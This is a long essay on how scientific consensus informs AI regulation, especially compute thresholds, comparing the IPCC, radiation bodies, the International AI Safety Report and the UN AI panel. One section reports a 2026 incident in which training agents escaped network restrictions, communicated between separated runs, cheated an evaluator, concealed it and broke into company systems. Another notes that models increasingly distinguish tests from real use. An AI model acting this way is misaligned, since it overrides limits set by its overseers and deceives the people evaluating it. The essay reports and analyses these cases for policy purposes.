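# Scientific consensus and the regulation of emerging technologies, with lessons for AI compute rules

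## What scientific consensus is and why regulators look for it

Scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field, based on accumulated evidence. Governments look for it when they regulate a new technology because their decisions depend on facts that officials can rarely establish for themselves, such as whether a chemical thins the ozone layer or whether an altered microbe can survive outside the laboratory. In the case of artificial intelligence, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have imposed legal duties on developers based on how much computing power they use to train a model, while scientists still disagree about how dangerous such models are and how well computing power predicts which ones are dangerous.

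### Evidence, consensus and binding rules

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), a paper addressed to AI's leading research conference, distinguishes evidence from consensus. It defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, which can include theory and simulation as well as experiments. Experts reach consensus when enough of that evidence accumulates. The step between them is synthesis, which means sorting through a scattered and sometimes contradictory literature. An assessment is a structured review in which experts state what the evidence shows and how confident they are.

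A field can produce a lot of research without reaching consensus. Bommasani points out that the 2025 conference drew more than 25,000 submissions when researchers still had very little evidence on basic questions such as what people use large AI models for.

Consensus does not require unanimity, and it rarely covers a whole subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It reports a high degree of convergence among its contributors on a few core findings, including that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts had anticipated and that current ways of managing the risks are insufficient. The contributors differ on how severe the risks may become. The question of whether there is "a consensus on AI risk" can therefore be answered usefully only for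 a specific claim.

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, unlike guidance or a voluntary commitment. Most AI risk management is still voluntary. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to handle the dangers of more capable models, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Because a company must obey a binding rule even if it dislikes it, the regulator owes the company reasons.

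Expert agreement helps to supply those reasons. It stands in for knowledge that the government does not have. Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with rapid technological change, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Expert agreement also answers the suspicion that officials chose scientists who would tell them what they wanted to hear. For this second purpose, how experts reach agreement matters as much as the agreement, because scientists chosen by an industry might agree completely and still persuade no one. Bommasani asks that the process be legitimate, meaning that the participants are real experts and other experts can easily join, and that the result be credible to outsiders, meaning that it rests on evidence and nobody coerced the participants.

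Even a legitimate and credible consensus leaves part of the decision open. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the current Safety Report, stated that consensus on the risks of advanced AI was "still being forged", and left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about an ambiguous risk. More data would reduce the ambiguity but would not settle how much caution is right, because people who accept the same estimate of a danger can reasonably disagree about how much of it to tolerate. Bommasani also concedes that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists at all. Consensus strengthens the case for a rule but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for one.

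### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Experts can also agree about how little they know, but the terms for this need care. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, as *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, adds a third category and defines all three by what is known about outcomes and their odds.

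- **Risk**: the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. An insurer with decades of records on house fires deals in risk.
- **Uncertainty**: the possible outcomes are known and the probabilities are not.
- **Ignorance**: only some of the possible outcomes are known, and nobody can put odds even on those.

Much of the argument about AI falls under uncertainty. A deliberately started pandemic is easy to describe. The UN panel reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered biological agents, but says the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Some of the argument falls under ignorance, because developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability standard.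 Computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, hold that a person can always state one, if only by asking at what odds she would bet. On their view, as *Towards inclusive social appraisal* summarises it, subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. Other probability theorists reply that there is sometimes no firm basis for confidence in any such number. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a regulator who hears "5%" needs to know whether the figure comes from ten thousand trials or from an expert's hunch. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes the European Food Safety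 Authority's workable compromise. Its assessors express their overall uncertainty in numbers as far as they can, and use the term "unquantified uncertainties" for whatever they judged relevant but could not include.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can restrict something that turns out to be harmless (a false positive) or permit something that turns out to be harmful (a false negative).

Ordinary scientific practice guards mainly against false alarms. In many fields, researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Yet they commonly plan studies with a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for, about four times the risk they accept of a false alarm. This makes sense within a research community, because scientists who build on a false finding waste their work, while later studies can still find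 an effect that one study missed.

A regulator is in a different position, because waiting for the next study is itself a decision with consequences. If the product is harmful, people go on being exposed to it in the meantime. A little arithmetic shows how far the two standards can diverge. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is harmful, *H* the loss from permitting it if it is, and *C* the loss from restricting it if it is not, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Restriction then has the lower expected loss whenever

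*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, the regulator should act once the probability of harm passes 10%, long before most scientists would call the harm established. If the needless restriction would do nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. The formula can't make the decision by itself, because under uncertainty nobody has a firm *p*, and people also dispute *H* and *C*. But it shows that the right standard of proof depends on the stakes, which a fixed scientific convention does not adjust for.

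Regulators sometimes fail to act on real hazards and sometimes impose needless restrictions. The European Environment Agency notes that most of the case histories in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* are false negatives, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The volume's subjects include leaded petrol and tobacco smoke. These cases don't show how often regulators err in each direction, because the agency was looking for ignored warnings, and it acknowledged that its first volume had left a gap on false positives. Needless restrictions are also harder to see than poisonings from lead, because a case history can't identify the patients who went without a drug that nobody developed. A later chapter proposes "criteria for action" alongside the usual criteria for causation, so that regulators can consider whether they know enough to act separately from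 whether science has shown that something causes harm.

### The evidence dilemma

When a technology develops slowly, a regulator can often reduce both errors by waiting. Waiting is riskier with AI because its capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma." Acting too early can entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

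The United Nations panel puts more weight on the second half. It argues that the proof policymakers need for a major decision may arrive too late to inform it. The panel notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A study that took two years to design, run and publish would have described models that nobody used any more. The panel nonetheless judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to better tests, methods for inspecting the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release.

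These two statements should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report where it sets out the dilemma. It is hard to deny that evidence lags behind the technology. But someone who fears a bad law can invoke the dilemma as easily as someone who fears a catastrophe, so it does not by itself favour either position.

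The evidence lags partly because AI advances quickly. Bengio and colleagues also list two other reasons: researchers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular output, and developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves. A pause in AI progress would give researchers time to work on the first problem, but it would not make developers share what they know.

### Why governments turned to computing power

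A regulator who decides to act despite all this still has to say which models the rule covers. "Dangerous models" is not a workable legal category when nobody can measure the danger reliably. Governments have settled on training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for that danger.

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what it does. One elementary calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. Chip makers use a similar unit, FLOP per second, for the speed of their hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰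 FLOP in a week at full speed. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach that total in a week, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. "Compute rule" is the wider term for any binding rule that is triggered by computing power or limits it, such as a duty to report a training run or a cap on computing power.

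Heim and Koessler give several reasons for the choice. Developers can easily calculate training compute, and the result is a single number, whereas the quality of a model's data or the range of its skills has many dimensions. They can also estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and they have a strong incentive to do so carefully because training is expensive. A regulator can therefore impose duties, such as protecting the model from theft, while the model is still being developed. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figures without seeing a developer's secrets. And a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model.

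The remaining reason is that very few companies use compute on this scale. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power for a final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. These figures assume 2024 rental rates that they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Bengio and colleagues estimate the full cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies can train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and each does so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A high threshold therefore exempts university laboratories and most start-ups.

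Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They describe the connection as a chain of imperfect correlations: more compute goes with fewer errors on the training task, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. They would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical. It finds problems with three assumptions behind any threshold: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, and that it will continue to do so as the field advances. Existing laws depend on companies' self-reported figures, and a fixed threshold stays the same while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Developers have also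 found other ways to improve performance, such as using more inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs after training.

### From a finding to a rule

A compute rule, like a rule on chemicals or crops, requires several kinds of work by different people. Researchers produce evidence. Assessors weigh it and say how sure they are. Lawyers, and eventually judges, ask whether it meets the legal test for the rule. Legislators or officials then decide, considering both kinds of error, and choose a trigger, the measurable condition that brings the duty into force. Afterwards, somebody has to revise the trigger as the technology and the evidence change. Real politics is messier than this sequence, and a decision often comes before the assessment, but the sequence helps to locate failures. A well-founded assessment can lead to a badly chosen trigger, and a trigger that worked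 when lawmakers chose it can become outdated because nobody has the job of updating it.

What the experts agree about also matters. Heim and Koessler break the design of a rule for AI models into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to those models, where to set the threshold on that metric, and what to require of models above it. The first two questions concern the danger, the next two concern the proxy for it, and the last concerns the remedy. Experts can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. They could all accept that some future model might help a novice build a biological weapon and still disagree about whether 10²⁶ FLOP is a sensible place to start looking for such a model. They could also accept that compute tracks capability well but doubt that the capability is dangerous.

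Evidence about remedies may be the scarcest. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that the people who use them rarely measure their real-world effects. Someone who is convinced of the danger and accepts compute as the measure could still oppose a cap on training runs because she expects developers to move the work abroad.

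## How expert panels turn research into a statement of consensus

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, has the most elaborate procedure for turning research into agreed findings. The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own, and its assessments state how certain each main finding is. People who propose or criticise scientific panels on AI usually compare them with the IPCC.

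### How the IPCC reaches agreement

A new IPCC assessment starts when governments agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by member governments, chooses the authors. According to Bommasani, who recommends the IPCC as a model for AI, the Bureau weighs expertise and the balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and ways to limit it.

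Each group spends several years on its volume. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors respond in writing, and review editors check that they have taken the comments seriously. The 2021 physical-science volume had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications and handled about 78,000 comments. Authors argue over a statement until they agree on its wording, rather than voting on findings. If they cannot agree, they lower the stated certainty or describe the competing interpretations.

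Governments come back at the end to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. Their delegates must reach consensus on every line, in a meeting that can last a week or more. The authors attend and can block any change that misrepresents the science. In exchange for this control, governments are not supposed to reopen the approved findings when they negotiate climate treaties.

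The authors' veto does more to keep false statements out of the summary than to prevent omissions. When governments approved the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, they cut several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material remained in the longer report, which governments do not edit line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this approval stage the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

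### Putting numbers on certainty

IPCC authors use two sets of terms for certainty. One set, "confidence", describes how good the grounds for a finding are. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. In the 2007 assessment, very high confidence meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high about 8 in 10, medium about 5 in 10, low about 2 in 10, and very low less than 1 in 10. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to its authors dropped these numbers and expressed confidence only in words.

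"Likelihood" is numerical, and authors use it when they can put a probability on an outcome.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
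| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so "likely" means only that the probability is at least two in three. When the IPCC gives a "likely range" for future warming, there may be a one in three chance that the true figure falls outside it, so the ends of the range are not the best and worst cases.

Fixed terms let anyone follow how agreement on a question has developed. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised that judgement to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

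In 1997, when the cautious sentence of 1995 was still the latest finding, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Its Senate objected mainly to the cost and the lack of targets for developing countries, and more certainty about the cause of warming would not have answered either objection.

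### What a consensus can leave out

The standard criticism of the IPCC is that its search for agreement leads it to understate extreme outcomes. The best-known example is the 2007 assessment, which projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century. Observers had already seen some glaciers speed up, but the assessment left rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets out of that range because its models could not simulate them.

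In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that this was a drawback of aiming for consensus. The experts could agree on the numbers from the models but not on how to quantify what the models missed, so they left that to the caveats. The 2001 assessment had put the top of its range at 88 centimetres. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, but someone who compared them without reading the notes might have concluded that the danger had shrunk. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give observations, ancient climate records and theory as much weight as models where the models were weak, and to report the range of views among its authors.

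Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical-science group, replied with several colleagues in *Science* in 2008. They pointed out that the assessment's summary had disclosed the omission, stating that larger rises could not be excluded and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper bound. A made-up upper bound would have been worse than none. The disclosure is a good defence of the authors' honesty but a weaker one of how the summary communicated the risk, because people often remember a number and forget the note under it.

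By 2021 the IPCC had found a better way to report projections of sea-level rise. It gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. With this format, a panel can tell governments about an extreme outcome without first agreeing on its probability.

Not all the errors are overly cautious. The 2007 assessment also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from an environmental group's report, and two rounds of review failed to remove it. After the mistake came to light, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the whole process.

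Bommasani accepts the criticism about extremes and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel on AI that reported only what all its members could accept might therefore say the least about the dangers that compute rules are meant to address.

### Assessing a danger without setting the limit

The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing it. Radiation protection goes further by assigning scientific assessment and policy recommendations to separate institutions. In 1955, while the United States and the Soviet Union were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Its members, scientists whom governments appoint, assess how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, but they don't set limits. The International Commission on Radiological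 Protection, a non-governmental body, recommends limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its safety standards on those recommendations, and national governments make the law.

The advantage of this arrangement is clearest at low doses. The commission recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources, apart from medical treatment. UNSCEAR puts the average dose from natural sources at about 2.4 millisieverts a year. Researchers can detect extra cancers fairly clearly in populations exposed to about 100 millisieverts or more, but below that any effect is hard to separate from ordinary variation in cancer rates. As a precaution, the commission assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. UNSCEAR can point out that nobody has shown this at very low doses, and in 2012 it advised against predicting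 deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations.

If one body both assessed the evidence and recommended limits, its scientists would have a motive to overstate the evidence to defend the limit, and every admission of doubt would sound like an argument for relaxing it. When separate bodies do these jobs, a government can keep a cautious limit and be candid about the evidence for it. The division does not keep politics out of the assessment, since governments still choose the scientists. It also requires a body to recommend limits. AI now has international bodies that assess the evidence, but none with the commission's task of recommending limits, so a legislature that wants a compute threshold has to turn the findings into a number of FLOP largely on its own.

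### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, resembles an IPCC volume in its breadth but differs in who makes the final decisions. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out procedures for the first report that gave the Chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Governments nominated an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on drafts but did not approve them. If the panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and members who still objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

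One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used that right in the interim report of May 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* records that he found its general tone excessively negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would therefore lose influence with policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. He objected to the report's tone and scope but did not dispute a particular scientific finding.

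The right to dissent apparently continued after the first report. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 ahead of the second edition, still says that dissenting views can be noted. But the February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has no section for differing views in its table of contents. Its advisory panel had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and more than 100 experts contributed. The disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser. Readers cannot tell how many of these experts accept a given sentence.

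Bengio and colleagues are more open about disagreement in the field at large. They explain that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect a significant fall in employment and wages. They also present four OECD scenarios for AI progress, from stagnation to acceleration, rather than a single forecast. Scenarios are one answer to the problem Oppenheimer raised, since experts can include an extreme case without agreeing on how probable it is.

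The 2026 edition separates what researchers have documented about risks from what they still infer from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The edition also considered loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss.

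The report appears far more often than an IPCC assessment, and its writers still found the schedule too slow. The first full edition came out in January 2025. By the autumn, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, were arguing that one report a year could not keep up with the field. They began to publish shorter "Key Updates". The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered capabilities and appeared in October. In November Bengio and colleagues published another on technical safeguards and risk management. The IPCC, by comparison, has completed six assessments since 1988. (The expert panels that assess the ozone layer, which report about every four years, fall between the two.)

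### The United Nations panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 as a standing body whose mandate covers only non-military uses. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

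The panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Between those dates, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the United Nations report. An IPCC working group would not normally finish a first draft in four months.

The report covers more ground than the Safety Report and gives more attention to who benefits from AI. The panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and that private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, will obey their instructions, and it warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could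 lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also listed questions on which it could not draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs. A US study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident that took place between May and July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

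The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR and wider research. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: the AI system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intend; it is capable enough to act on that goal; and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

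The UN panel's brief appeared seven months after the Safety Report found that current systems could not yet pose a risk of loss of control, but the two bodies define the term differently. In the Safety Report, it means that humans have no clear way to regain control. The UN panel sets a lower bar, which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in this case. The brief adds evidence of misaligned behaviour outside a laboratory, which bears on both definitions, but because the definitions differ, the two reports may not show a change in expert opinion.

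The panel issued its brief about two months after the incident ended, whereas the IPCC takes years. It published the text as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates alongside the earlier versions. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

### Does the panel smooth over dissent?

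Under the resolution that created it, the panel is to produce scientific assessments, and its members describe their mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Their preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among them, and members are not expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, object that readers cannot tell which points the members disputed. They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

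The charge is fair with respect to the members' own views. The report does not present AI science as settled, since it includes contrasting studies and a frank list of evidence gaps. But a government cannot learn from conflicting studies of young workers' employment whether the panel itself was split, for instance on how much space to give catastrophic risks. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on those risks reflects the interests of prominent members, and nobody outside the panel can test this without an account of how it chose its topics. The press release on the September brief has a similar gap. It gives two readings of the incident, one that the companies neglected basic cybersecurity and a graver one that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. It presents the first as the default interpretation but does not give the number of members who favour each.

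Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter the panel's conclusions, as they can at the IPCC. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. If so, its authors have more freedom over their summary than the IPCC's do. But no government has accepted the findings line by line, as governments do at the IPCC, so any of them can disown the report without contradicting itself. To guard against conflicts of interest, the panel requires members to disclose their interests, but the critics want those declarations published, along with the amounts and conditions of its funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund.

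A panel's choice of definitions can also conceal a disagreement. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's description of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of humans. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this wording will overlook developers. The rest of the panel's report makes that less likely than he suggests, since it attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment and explains how many of those decisions private firms make. But lawmakers often copy definitions, and this one is not a scientific finding just because forty panel members approved it.

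The panel could easily adopt several of the remedies that Tucker and colleagues propose. It could publish the threshold at which it declares a consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and use calibrated terms like the IPCC's. An earlier proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have attached notes of dissent to reports and let an Advisory Council amend and approve the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Notes of dissent would address the critics' main point. Voting on the wording is riskier, because a large enough majority could approve a sentence that the scientists who know the subject best think is wrong.

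### Is there still a void?

In 2025, Bommasani described a "complete void" where AI should have had a way to form consensus. He considered the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence. The report identifies existing agreement, but he thought its writers were too stretched to create agreement as well. He also argued that the AI summits are too political. He proposed that NeurIPS, the AI research conference, fill the gap with a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could reach far more of the field than a committee can.

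Bommasani considers two objections: some researchers think policy is not the conference's business, and others think the field is too divided. He replies to the second that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He discusses a third difficulty more briefly, which is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and the industry has an interest in the rules. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this with the kind of conflict-of-interest process it already uses for reviewing papers. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but NeurIPS would still depend on its sponsors.

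Bommasani set the UN panel aside in a footnote because its function was still unclear and remarks by President Trump had put its future in doubt. The panel has since published a report and a brief, so the claim of a complete void no longer holds. It is permanent, and its members deliberate and issue statements as a group. Some of these statements express the sort of technical agreement Bommasani wanted. For example, the members concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. This conclusion matters for compute rules, which usually attach duties to a model because of how its developer trained it.

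But by Bommasani's criteria, the panel fills only part of the gap. He wants a process that other experts can easily join, but only about one applicant in 65 won a seat. The preliminary report did not go through open rounds of review like the IPCC's, and it describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The panel also has not published a rule for deciding when its members agree. Its work so far is better described as the considered view of forty well-chosen people than as the consensus of a field, which would have to be checked against a much larger group, for instance by surveying experts.

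The gap is widest on the questions whose answers regulators would use most directly. One of Bommasani's two examples of issues ripe for consensus was how to design the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. He found that some researchers support compute thresholds, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. An IPCC-style finding on that question would state which of these positions the evidence supports, with what confidence, and who dissents.

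## How much AI experts agree, and how agreement is measured

Researchers usually measure agreement across a field by counting the positions that scientists take in published papers or by surveying the scientists. Climate researchers have done both and got much the same answer. In AI, most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the results depend heavily on how the question was worded and who answered it.

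### Counting positions in papers

The best-known count is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013). It began as a volunteer project at Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science. The team searched a database for journal articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944. Two volunteers read each abstract, without seeing who wrote it or where it was published, and rated it on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from stating that humans had caused most of the recent warming to stating that they had caused less than half of it, with "no position" in the middle.

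The coding took a good deal of judgement. The two raters initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16%, and a third person decided those.

About two thirds of the abstracts (66.4%) took no position on the cause of warming. Another 32.6% endorsed the view that humans were causing it, 0.7% rejected that view and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. Cook and colleagues excluded the abstracts that took no position and reported that 97.1% of the rest endorsed the consensus. They then emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. Only 14% replied, but their ratings gave almost the same figure, 97.2%. These respondents also classed more than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position as endorsements. The self-ratings were a useful check because the volunteers who rated the abstracts all accepted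 the consensus and might have read agreement into neutral abstracts.

The same abstracts can support very different percentages, depending on what one counts and what one divides by.

| Counted as agreement | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that endorse human-caused warming | Abstracts that take a position | 97.1% |
| Abstracts that endorse human-caused warming | All abstracts | 32.6% |
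| Abstracts that explicitly attribute most warming since 1950 to humans | All abstracts | 0.3% |
| Abstracts that do not reject human-caused warming | All abstracts | 99.3% |

Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) arrived at the figure of 0.3% in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* by counting only explicit statements that humans had caused most of the warming, which they argued was the standard definition of the consensus. A reply on Skeptical Science objected that this ignored 98% of the papers that endorse the consensus, and that the same method would find less than 1% agreement on evolution. The reply is convincing about the arithmetic, since scientists rarely restate in an abstract what their readers already accept. But the critics had a point, because most of the endorsements in the 97% support the statement that humans are causing warming, which is weaker than saying that humans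 have caused most of it.

The economist Richard Tol made a different criticism, arguing in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that the sample was unrepresentative and the data poor. In his later *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he asked how the team had kept its raters independent of one another, but said that good answers would establish the paper as "our best estimate of the consensus."

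Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, updated the count. They added the phrase "climate change" to the search, found 88,125 papers published since 2012, and rated a random 3,000. After they removed papers that were not about climate science, 2,718 remained, four of them sceptical. If papers that take no position count as agreement, the consensus is 99.85%. If they are left out, as in the earlier count, 849 papers remain and the figure is 99.53%.

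Lynas and his co-authors preferred to include papers that stated no position, because they thought it unlikely that researchers who doubted human-caused climate change would keep publishing studies of its effects without raising the question. They also cited James Powell's argument that the earlier method would fail to find a consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists no longer bother to affirm the theory. Several members of Cook's team had answered that a paper on seafloor spreading implicitly affirms plate tectonics, and that their method would count it.

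The choice of how to count papers that take no position changes the result for climate change by a third of a percentage point, but it could decide the result for AI policy. Most AI papers don't address whether a compute threshold is a good idea. If those papers are counted as agreeing, nearly the whole literature supports thresholds, but the same rule would also show nearly all of it agreeing that thresholds are a mistake. Excluding those papers avoids this contradiction but leaves only papers by the few researchers who chose to write about policy. Counting papers works best on questions that a field has already debated thoroughly.

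### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

A high percentage of agreement among experts doesn't by itself show that they are right. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that someone who cannot judge the evidence may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement only if knowledge is the best explanation for that agreement. Experts might instead agree because of luck, a shared bias or a deliberate decision to present a united front. Miller gives three conditions, which a community can meet to varying degrees.

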